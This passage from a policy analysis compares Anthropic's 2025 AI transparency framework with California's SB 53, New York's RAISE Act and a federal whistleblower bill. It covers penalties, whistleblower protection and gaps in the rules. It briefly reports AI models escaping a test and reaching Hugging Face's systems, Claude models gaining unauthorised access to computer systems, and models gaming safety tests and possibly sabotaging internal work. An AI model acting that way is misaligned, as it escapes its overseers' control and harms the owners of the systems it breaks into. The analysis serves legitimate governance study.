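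Even 2 percent is unlikely to stop a company that can afford a frontier training run, since $2 million is a fiftieth of the cost of one such run by SB 1047's figure. The later increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million reduces the burden further. But these estimates only hold if the duties consist mainly of writing and publishing documents. Frequent independent testing could cost far more, and a government power to block releases, which Anthropic asked for in 2026, could do much more damage to a small competitor if officials used it badly. Reason's objection therefore applies better to Anthropic's later proposal than to the one that followed the article.

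Legislators can also lower thresholds after companies have accepted the law. In *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, Washenko (7 December 2026) reported that a California bill, the Assure Act, would extend the state's AI rules to more companies. A start-up that is exempt today can't count on staying exempt. Whether a wider scope protects established companies depends on the duties that come with it. Extending a short reporting duty to a lab like Birch would close a gap, but requiring a ten-person company to hire an outside auditor could easily drive it out of the field.

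#### Disagreement among the large companies

Established companies haven't jointly supported these rules, as they probably would if the rules mainly protected them. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic was at odds with other big technology firms over the Massachusetts Senate's proposal, which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks.

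This is fairly good evidence against the idea that the large companies want such rules in order to shut out start-ups. Anthropic may still expect an advantage over Google and OpenAI. A company that already spends more on safety testing loses less when everyone has to do it, and it may win customers who care about safety. That would be a different commercial motive from the one Reason described, and the rivals who would lose are among the richest companies in the world.

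## How would the rules be enforced and whistleblowers protected?

Anthropic's 2025 framework has three enforcement clauses. The first would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about whether a company complies with its Secure Development Framework (SDF). The second would let the attorney general seek civil penalties (fines that don't require a criminal conviction) for "material violations". The third would give companies a 30-day right to cure (time to correct a violation before facing a penalty). Anthropic didn't specify penalty amounts, so a legislator could set the maximum fine at $10,000 or $100 million and still follow the proposal.

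It is unclear whether "intentionally" applies only to false statements or also to misleading ones. In the accompanying post, Anthropic wrote that it should be illegal for a lab to "lie", and that this would focus enforcement on "purposeful misconduct". If the rule covers only purposeful misconduct, the attorney general would have to prove what the company knew, which usually requires internal messages or a witness.

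A company could probably also break the law without lying, by ignoring a promise in the SDF it would have to follow. The attorney general could seek a penalty only for a material violation, and Anthropic did not define "material."

### Penalties in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more specific, and in most respects stricter.

| | Anthropic's 2025 framework | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
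|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements | False or misleading ones about compliance with the SDF | False or misleading ones about compliance with the company's framework, about catastrophic risk, or about how the company manages it | The same as in California |
| Excuse for honest mistakes | A false statement must be intentional | The statement was in good faith and reasonable | The same as in California |
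| Maximum penalty | Not given | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can seek it | The attorney general | Only the state attorney general | Only the state attorney general |
| Time to cure | 30 days | None | None |
| Whistleblower clause | The SDF must describe the company's own process | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None |

The states' ban on false statements covers more than Anthropic's does. Suppose a company follows its SDF exactly but tells reporters that its model can't help anyone make a weapon, when its own tests show that it can. That would be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it would probably be legal under Anthropic's framework because it isn't about compliance.

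The states also treat honest mistakes differently. California's text excuses a false statement only if it was both sincere and reasonable, so a careless executive's sincere belief is not a defense. The excuse covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty whatever it believed. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, good faith might protect OpenAI from a penalty for what it said about its compliance, but not for the release itself if a court read the policy differently than OpenAI did.

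California and New York both cut their penalties by a factor of ten before their laws were final. Late amendments to California's SB 53 reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

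The remaining fines are small for the companies that might have to pay them. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, earns $1 million in about seventeen and a half hours. One with $50 billion earns it in about ten minutes. Neither act explains how to count violations, so a court might treat several false documents as several offences. Even so, the fine alone is unlikely to deter a large company from skipping an expensive test. A public lawsuit over a false safety claim might deter it, because the company could lose customers.

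New York also has a smaller penalty that does not require a lawsuit. Under the State Senate's text, the office that administers the act can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it.

### A company that certifies a test it did not run

Suppose a company called Elm promises in its SDF to run a two-month laboratory trial before releasing any model that scores highly on biology tests. Elm then releases such a model without the trial to meet a launch date. An executive certifies on Elm's behalf that it has followed its SDF, knowing that the trial never happened.

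The attorney general would have a strong case under Anthropic's framework because the executive knowingly made a false statement about compliance. Elm also failed to follow its SDF. Customers and competitors could not sue, because the framework gives that power only to the attorney general.

The lie would be hard to detect because the framework does not require an outside audit, and a system card describing an invented trial may look just like one describing a real trial. Unless Elm is careless, the attorney general will probably learn of the lie only from an employee.

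The right to cure could then let Elm avoid a fine. Suppose the attorney general notifies Elm four months after the release. Anthropic did not say what would count as a cure, or whether a company could cure a deliberate lie. If Elm only has to withdraw the certificate and publish a correct one, it will have sold an untested model for four months without penalty. An executive deciding whether to skip a trial would know that the company could probably avoid a fine even if someone found out.

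If a cure has to undo the violation, Elm can't cure this one. It can't complete a two-month trial in 30 days, and a later correction wouldn't change the fact that the certificate was false when Elm signed it. A bill could settle the matter by limiting the right to cure to unintentional errors, such as a missing section or a document posted in the wrong place. A grace period is sensible for such errors because it saves the attorney general from suing over paperwork. California and New York have no such period, but their penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a small error can carry a small penalty.

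A cure period can also expose the person who reported the violation. If only five people at Elm knew about the missing trial, the company could infer from the attorney general's letter that one of them had probably reported it. Elm would then have a month to look for that person before any case began. This makes protection against retaliation more important under Anthropic's proposal than under the state laws.

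### How a lie about compliance would protect the person who reports it

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not create new protections for whistleblowers. It relied on the ban on lying to bring existing ones into play:

1. Elm certifies publicly that it is following its SDF.
2. The new law makes it illegal to lie in that certificate.
3. An employee who reports the lie is therefore reporting a violation of law, and not only a broken company promise.
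4. Laws that protect people who report violations of law then forbid Elm to punish the employee.

If a company's safety policy is purely voluntary, an employee who found that the company had ignored it would usually have no legal violation to report, unless the company had also broken a law, for example by deceiving investors.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Congress protects private-sector whistleblowers through separate statutes on particular subjects. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists food safety, money laundering and corporate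 fraud among those subjects.

A federal transparency law would not automatically join that list. If Congress had enacted the July 2025 clauses and nothing else, an employee who reported Elm's lie would have relied mostly on state law for protection. The framework would have helped a little, because an SDF must describe how the company protects employees from retaliation. If Elm fired the employee, it would violate its own SDF, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the employee would not get the job back or receive any money.

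Anthropic improved the proposal in December 2025 by saying that the law should also forbid a lab to "punish employees who raise concerns about violations". That would give federal law its own ban on retaliation, but it would still protect only people who report violations.

### What California and New York law protect

Many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, where two sets of protections apply. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees in general when they report something to the government or a manager that they have reasonable cause to believe violates state or federal law. An Elm employee in California could rely on this section when reporting a violation of either SB 53 or a federal law based on Anthropic's framework.

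SB 53 adds stronger protections for employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if it breaks no rule. They can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in the same kind of role with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

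SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The burden of proof can decide a case, because companies rarely admit to retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and an outsider can't tell who is right.

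These stronger protections cover few people. Late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the legislature for narrowing eligibility. An engineer who builds a product and happens to see a dangerous test result is probably not responsible for managing that risk, so they have only the general protection for reporting violations.

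SB 53 does not protect warnings to the press or the public either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 would bar contracts that prevent safety staff from going to the attorney general, but it does not clearly bar a company from paying them not to speak publicly.

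New York's final act has no whistleblower clause. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* reported that an earlier version would have required employers to post notices of employees' rights and let employees ask a court for an injunction. The omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects reports of dangers to the public. The law firm Sanford Heisler notes that the section now covers independent contractors and former staff, gives them two years to sue, and allows punitive damages and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. A product engineer in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California.

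### A company that honestly follows a weak policy

Suppose another company, Fir, has a minimal SDF that promises one round of weapons tests a year and leaves the rest to its chief executive. This year's tests show that a new model gives detailed help with making a nerve agent. The chief executive reads the report and releases the model without adding safeguards. Fir publishes an accurate system card and truthfully certifies that it has followed its SDF.

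Under Anthropic's 2025 framework, the attorney general could do almost nothing about Fir, because Fir did not lie or break its promises. The framework does not define "unreasonable" risk, so it would be hard to argue that Fir's SDF is too vague. The right to cure would not matter, since Fir has no violation to correct. Nobody would have had the power to block the release, because Anthropic did not propose that power until 2026.

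The whistleblower mechanism would not work either, because an employee who objected would have no violation to report. In California, SB 53 would still protect a member of Fir's safety team who warned the attorney general. The attorney general could not fine Fir for the danger itself, but could pass the warning to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. A Fir engineer outside the safety team would lack comparable protection in California, but would probably have it in New York.

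Even for the safety team, SB 53 protects a warning about a danger only if the danger meets a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues thought it unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Under SB 53, the employee would have needed good reason to expect a disaster on that scale, and a break-in at one company might not qualify.

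In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Anthropic's proposal, a year later, would also make it illegal to lie about compliance, but it would not help an employee whose company was open about taking a dangerous risk.

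### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect the engineer at Fir. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It covers reports of any AI-related violation of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

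The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, considers the clause about dangers the bill's most important feature. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. An employee would still need a reasonable belief that the danger was real, so a vague worry about AI would not be enough.

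The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would also cover people who work outside frontier developers, such as someone at a hospital that uses a dangerous AI system. A worker could go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager, but the bill does not mention the press.

Suppose Fir fired the engineer for writing to a senator. The engineer would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the engineer could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The engineer could win reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Fir could not use an employment contract to take away these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first.

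OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill over SB 53 because it protects more people and covers a wider range of disclosures. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that the federal bill could leave out evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because all the frontier AI statutes enacted so far are state laws. An employee who reported a minor breach of SB 53 to a federal agency might have no claim under the federal bill.

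The bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* page still listed the bill as in committee more than a year after it was introduced, with no hearings or other activity.

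In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. But a 50–46 Senate vote kept that chamber's version of the bill off the floor, the watchdog group POGO (2026) reported in September. The two chambers were then preparing to negotiate a final text, possibly starting from the Senate committee's bill, which predates the amendment. Unless the negotiators add the protections or Congress passes them separately, supporters will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

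Whistleblower groups also worry that Congress might want federal preemption of state AI laws in return for passing the bill. A December 2025 coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) supported the bill but opposed any such deal. The coalition argued that if Congress removed the state laws, employees would have fewer violations to report and less reason to expect the government to act. The bill's clause about dangers would still protect employees from being fired, but their warnings would achieve little if no official had the power to respond, as in Fir's case.

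### The companies' own whistleblowing policies

An employee who is worried about a model will often tell the company first, so the company's internal whistleblowing policy matters even where the law is strong. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, found that only two of six major AI companies had published their policies. OpenAI did so in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreements, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments.

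Anthropic therefore published its own whistleblower process several months after it began proposing that companies describe theirs publicly. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), Anthropic said it had a policy but had not made it public. Asked why, it gave no reason but said it expected to share more "in the near future".

The policy Anthropic published covers only suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic said that other, unpublished policies dealt with other misconduct. Employees can report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

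This arrangement has a weakness, because the officer also helps decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. An employee who disagrees with such a decision may have to choose between sending the complaint to someone who helped make it and accusing that person of wrongdoing. The February 2026 rewrite of the RSP probably also narrowed what employees can report under this policy, because it left fewer fixed obligations that a decision could violate.

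AIWI praised Anthropic for promising to monitor how well the policy works through internal and external reviews, and called it the first frontier company to do so publicly. It also credited Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is a little generous, because SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel was due to take effect two weeks later. The act does not, however, require companies to publish their policies.

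Some evidence suggests that internal reporting is risky. AIWI cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, showing that 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally. Among the retaliation cases the commission documented, the figure was 95 percent. These figures describe different groups, so they do not measure how much internal reporting raises the risk. But if an employee goes straight to a regulator, the company may take longer to learn who made the report, and it can't easily retaliate until it does.

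Anthropic's 2025 framework would make the four companies that had not published their policies describe at least how employees can raise concerns about the SDF. This would change current practice, unlike many of the framework's other requirements. The framework would not require the companies to accept anonymous reports, send complaints to someone independent, or publish how many they receive and what happens to the people who make them.

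## What did critics say was missing from the 2025 framework?

Few people criticised the two-page framework in detail when Anthropic published it in July 2025, and some early reactions were fairly positive. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it was nice to see "a concrete plan coming from industry", according to *Fight to make frontier AI less secretive* in the AI newsletter The Deep View. He had heard many chief executives ask for regulation and then "shoot down anything specific that gets proposed". But his organisation later argued that SB 53, which requires more than the framework does, would be inadequate as a federal standard.

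Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) called the framework "very light on detail" and noted that Anthropic had done this on purpose. The newsletter considered the requirements to publish documents and not lie about compliance modest, but better than nothing. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), a post based on the AI Lab Watch website, was harsher. It rated Anthropic's policy recommendations as better for safety than its competitors', "despite not including real regulation", and said that the company basically opposed any regulation beyond transparency.

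Most of the detailed criticism came later and addressed laws or company policies that resemble the framework. It applies to the framework only where the framework shares the weakness being criticized.

Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism in the post that introduced the framework. It argued that methods for evaluating models go out of date within months, so rigid government standards would be counterproductive, and it called its proposal a "practical first step". The pace of change is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but several of the omissions don't involve testing methods. There was also a political reason to ask for little. Axios wrote that the Trump administration was "not interested in strict rules" and that transparency was a "light-touch way to approach policy".

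### Omissions that critics raised

#### Independent audits

Under the framework, each company would certify its own compliance. The Deep View compared self-certified safety frameworks to "oil companies writing environmental reports" and said it would prefer outside auditors. It conceded that deciding who was qualified would be hard and that auditors would struggle to keep up with the technology.

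Anthropic used to support auditing more strongly. In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), sent to a US Commerce Department agency studying the subject, the company wrote that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced AI systems. It hoped to help build "an auditing framework for AI that various government agencies can implement". In 2024 it still wanted some way to verify companies' statements, but the 2025 framework has none.

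The best argument for waiting came from someone outside Anthropic, more than a year later. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that it was too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing" when it came to the risk that humans lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about that risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour only because its training taught it to game such tests.

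Cotra's argument is convincing for audits that try to decide whether a model is safe, but much less so for audits that only check whether a company ran the tests it promised.

Access to company information would probably be a bigger obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. It recommended that auditors examine the whole company, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposed a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" to standardise what different kinds of audit can establish. An audit requirement would therefore achieve much less without a right to see internal records.

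The European Union reached a compromise on outside evaluation in the same week that Anthropic published its framework. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to use external evaluators only if a new model might pose a greater risk than models already on the EU market, according to a drafter quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. This limits the cost, because a company can release a model no more dangerous than existing ones without hiring evaluators. Anthropic had signed the code by September 2025, so it accepted outside evaluation in Europe within about two months of leaving it out of its American proposal. This suggests that Anthropic considered the requirement workable, although signing a code under an existing law is not the same as asking Congress for a new duty.

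Unless the law requires outside testing, it depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. The 2025 framework would not have required Anthropic to accept the test or to tell the public that it had refused.

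SB 53 did not fill this gap, because it leaves audits optional. Anthropic's 2026 framework does ask for independent evaluation.

#### A minimum standard for safety frameworks

A Secure Development Framework (SDF) has to describe how a company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, but it does not have to meet any standard of quality. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that AI companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. Gallagher thought the problem went further, because the companies are "also writing the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". She was criticising companies' existing safety policies in 2026, but the framework would have given such policies legal force without improving them.

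Europe's stricter code drew a similar complaint. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, said the code gave companies "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", because they decide for themselves which risks are systemic and how much risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's framework leaves companies at least as much discretion. It names the risks but doesn't specify what level of each is unacceptable.

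Companies have already used this discretion to loosen their policies in ways the 2025 framework would have allowed. The Deep View reported that OpenAI had said it would consider releasing models it rated as "high risk" or even "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Anthropic made a similar change when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the rewrite, summarised the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

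Anthropic's general reply applies better to this omission than to any of the others. In 2025 nobody knew which tests or safeguards would still make sense two years later, and Anthropic expected standards to become firmer as "consensus best practices emerge". But a statute can set a minimum without naming a test, for example by requiring every company to state the conditions under which it would not release a model. Such a rule would not go out of date when the tests changed, and most of the policies that METR compared already contained such conditions.

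SB 53 requires companies to write about more subjects, but it does not set a standard for how good their safeguards must be. Anthropic's 2026 framework comes closer to doing so, since outsiders would evaluate the models.

#### Harms short of catastrophe

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, thinks that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She made this criticism in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, a 2026 news article. The article mentions that people had misused Claude to commit fraud, try to write malware and steal Mexican government data.

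Khlaaf was talking about Anthropic's own policies, but the framework has the same focus. In the week the framework was published, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The next day xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, apparently without publishing any safety information about it. If the framework had been law and had covered xAI, the company would have had to publish a system card with the results of its tests for weapons and autonomy risks, but it could have left out the chatbot's praise of Hitler.

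Anthropic left these harms out deliberately. It had said in 2024 that a law should impose no burdens unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it called the 2025 proposal "targeted". A narrow law is easier to pass and enforce. Laws on fraud, privacy and consumer protection already cover many everyday harms, so it is reasonable to leave ordinary chatbot errors to them.

Large-scale manipulation is a harder case because it can affect a whole society without killing anyone. The EU code treats "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. OpenAI had recently stopped pre-release testing of its models for manipulation and mass disinformation, according to The Deep View, and the framework would have given it no reason to resume.

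Neither SB 53 nor the 2026 framework filled this gap, since both are about catastrophic risk. Anthropic did publish separate economic proposals in June 2026, which Amodei presented together with the safety framework. They cover AI's effects on workers and how to share its financial benefits.

### Omissions visible only in the text

The July 2025 commentators did not mention the next five omissions, which show up in comparisons of the framework with Anthropic's earlier statements, the EU code, SB 53 and later research.

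#### Reports of safety incidents

The framework does not require a company to tell anyone when something goes wrong. A system card describes tests the company ran before release, so it can't cover later failures. Regulators in other industries learn a great deal from accidents and near misses, and a company that knows only about its own incidents may repeat a mistake a competitor has already made.

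Anthropic has voluntarily disclosed serious incidents that the 2025 framework would have let it keep private, as long as it did not make false statements about following its SDF. It disclosed the espionage campaign of September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It said it planned to work with METR on an independent review.

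The argument about outdated evaluation methods doesn't explain this omission, because a company doesn't need an evaluation method to report that its model broke into someone's computer. Legislators do have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report, but others did this at about the same time. The EU code requires companies to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the version of SB 53 that Senator Wiener presented that same week required companies to report "the most critical safety incidents" to the state's attorney general.

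The final text of California's SB 53 kept a reporting duty, which was missing from the 2025 framework. Anthropic's 2026 framework defines a "critical safety incident".

#### Models used only inside the company

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Employees might use it to write software, run experiments or help build its successor. If the model sabotaged the company's work, or someone inside the company misused it, the harm could occur without any public release.

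Most of the framework's duties begin at deployment. A company must have an SDF in place "prior to deployment" and publish a system card "at the time of deployment". It must also publish the SDF under which it is "currently developing" models. That SDF could cover internal use of the models, but the framework doesn't require it to.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why it is hard for laws to cover models used inside the companies that develop them. Legislators tend to assume that a company develops a model before deploying it, but a model can do useful work inside the company while its developers are still improving it. The paper identifies three features that can leave internal use outside a law: a broad exemption for research, a narrow definition of deployment, and risk thresholds that the company sets for itself. Anthropic's framework has no research exemption,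 but it leaves "deployment" undefined and lets companies set their own thresholds.

Anthropic gave no reason for concentrating on deployment. Two possible reasons are that customers can be harmed only by models they can reach, directly or indirectly, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping unreleased products secret, though a confidential report to the government would protect that secrecy. Some companies have voluntarily gone further than the proposal. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites both an OpenAI account of how the company monitors its internal coding agents for misbehaviour and METR's review of a pilot report that Anthropic wrote in the summer of 2025 about the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic was therefore working on this kind of disclosure at about the time it left the subject out of its proposal.

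SB 53 only partly fills this gap. A large developer must address internal use in its published framework, and the state receives some information in confidence, but public reports on individual models are still required only when the models are released. Some of the duties in California and New York depend on whether internal use is "extensive", which neither state defines. The word could refer to how long the company has used the model, how many employees use it or how much they rely on it. California may have to settle such questions as it applies the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

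Anthropic's 2026 definition of catastrophic risk covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, which is broad enough to include internal use.

#### Hacking

Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most hacking. This is the strangest omission, because Anthropic had warned about hacking for two years. The Deep View's article listed the risks that the framework covers without mentioning this omission, then quoted one of Anthropic's warnings a few paragraphs later.

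Anthropic did not explain why the framework left out hacking. Its own scaling policy had no threshold for hacking either. The uncertainty behind that might have been a reason not to require particular safeguards, but including hacking in the framework would only have required companies to describe how they assessed the risk. Most leading companies already did so in their own policies. Nine months later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, a risk the SDF would not have had to mention.

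SB 53 covers some cyberattacks, and Anthropic recommended in 2026 that federal law follow SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But this leaves a large gap, because SB 53 counts an attack only if it could cause a catastrophe and the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Human operators approved each stage of the 2025 espionage campaign, so a similar attack might not count, however much of the work the model did.

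#### Theft of model weights

Despite its name, a Secure Development Framework would not have to describe how the company protects its model weights from theft. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which would make most of the safeguards in the system card useless.

The risk was already known. That same week, Transformer noted reports that OpenAI had tightened its controls on sensitive information and its vetting of staff. Anthropic's own policy included security standards for model weights, and in March 2025 Anthropic had welcomed the idea that companies should disclose how they protect their models from theft.

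A company could treat security as one of the "mitigations" its SDF has to describe, but it could also leave security out. Anthropic may have been cautious because details of a security system can help a thief. However, the framework already lets companies redact information that would compromise a model's security, so it could have required a general description of security measures without much danger.

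SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. The word "storage" in Anthropic's 2026 definition suggests the company now also wants the law to cover risks from theft.

#### Power to stop a release

The framework would not let anyone outside the company delay a release. The attorney general could only seek a fine once people were already using the model.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, criticised the EU code for letting companies publish their model reports after deployment. His organisation said that risky models could reach the market "without necessary checks and balances". Anthropic's framework has the same problem, because the system card is not due until the day of release.

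Anthropic's general reply partly explains this omission. An official who blocks a model as too dangerous needs a test that shows the danger, and in 2025 the available tests were often inconclusive. A bad test could keep a harmless, useful model off the market.

The law could have included a more limited power that did not depend on such tests, letting a court delay a release if the company had not published an SDF or had skipped a test promised in it. A judge would only have had to check whether the company had done what it said it would. Anthropic did not explain why it preferred a fine, which would apply only after the company had 30 days to correct the violation.

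The 2025 framework left it entirely to developers to decide whether to hold back a model that seems to have gone wrong, and SB 53 contains no power to block a release. Anthropic asked for such a power in 2026. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers hold back a model that seems to have gone wrong, by choice or because they have to.

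### The complaint that disclosure rules go too far

Parts of the technology industry thought even a duty to publish was a mistake. After Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, the industry group Chamber of Progress opposed it, saying "its transparency mandates carry serious risks". OpenAI also opposed the bill. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed New York's RAISE Act, and Jack Clark, who led Anthropic's policy work, criticised it too.

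One version of this objection is that disclosure rules are premature because the danger is unproven. Anthropic conceded in its 2025 post that "views differ on whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks". If the risks are decades away, companies would spend money on documents that protect nobody, and readers might mistake a long safety report for evidence of danger. But the uncertainty is also a reason for disclosure, because legislators need test results most when they don't know how dangerous the models are. Cotra also argues that nobody can develop good safety standards from judgments that companies keep private.

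Much of Silicon Valley also fought the California and New York laws on the ground that they would stifle the AI boom, WIRED reported. There is little sign of this so far. In September 2026, almost nine months after SB 53 took effect, Cotra described AI progress that was already very fast and appeared to be accelerating. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training, but they did so to improve safety after their models had misbehaved. Nine months under one state's law is limited evidence, and it doesn't show how heavier rules would affect the industry.

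The fear that light rules would lead to heavier ones has proved more accurate. Illinois added compulsory audits within a year of SB 53, and Anthropic began asking states for tougher laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that "transparency and self reporting are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems. Anthropic had acknowledged this possibility in 2025, when it said that the published documents could help policymakers decide whether further regulation was warranted. A company that opposed any further regulation therefore had good reason to oppose the initial rules.

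It is less clear that the transparency laws caused the later demands. Fernandez attributed those demands to AI becoming more capable, which would have happened without SB 53. California's legislature had also passed the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024, before any of the transparency laws existed.

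## Do published safety frameworks and system cards tell outsiders enough?

Anthropic's 2025 proposal relies on the public and lawmakers being able to use published documents to tell careful AI developers from careless ones. For this to work, developers have to publish the documents with enough information for readers to compare companies. If the aim is to make AI safer, publishing also has to affect what companies do.

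Researchers have studied safety frameworks and system cards in some detail. There is much less evidence about how the companies behave, partly because SB 53, the first American law to require these documents, took effect only on 1 January 2026.

### Which companies publish

The twelve companies with published safety frameworks include most of the best-known American developers. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six others that had promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit and not published one, including Mistral in France and Zhipu AI in China. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. Zhipu makes GLM-5.3, the downloadable model that proved able to write exploits. So outsiders lack documents for some of the models they have most reason to ask about.

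Companies that already had frameworks have kept them since SB 53 took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects nearly every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI all issued new versions in 2026.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53, is harder to use than its voluntary scaling policy. When Anthropic first posted the framework, readers could not easily copy or download the text. Stelling and colleagues chose to score the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. By July 2026 the framework was in its fourth version. Anthropic listed the changes between versions, but Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier texts from its site, so readers could not check the list against them.

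### What the safety frameworks leave out

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria in four groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them and responds to them, and who is responsible.

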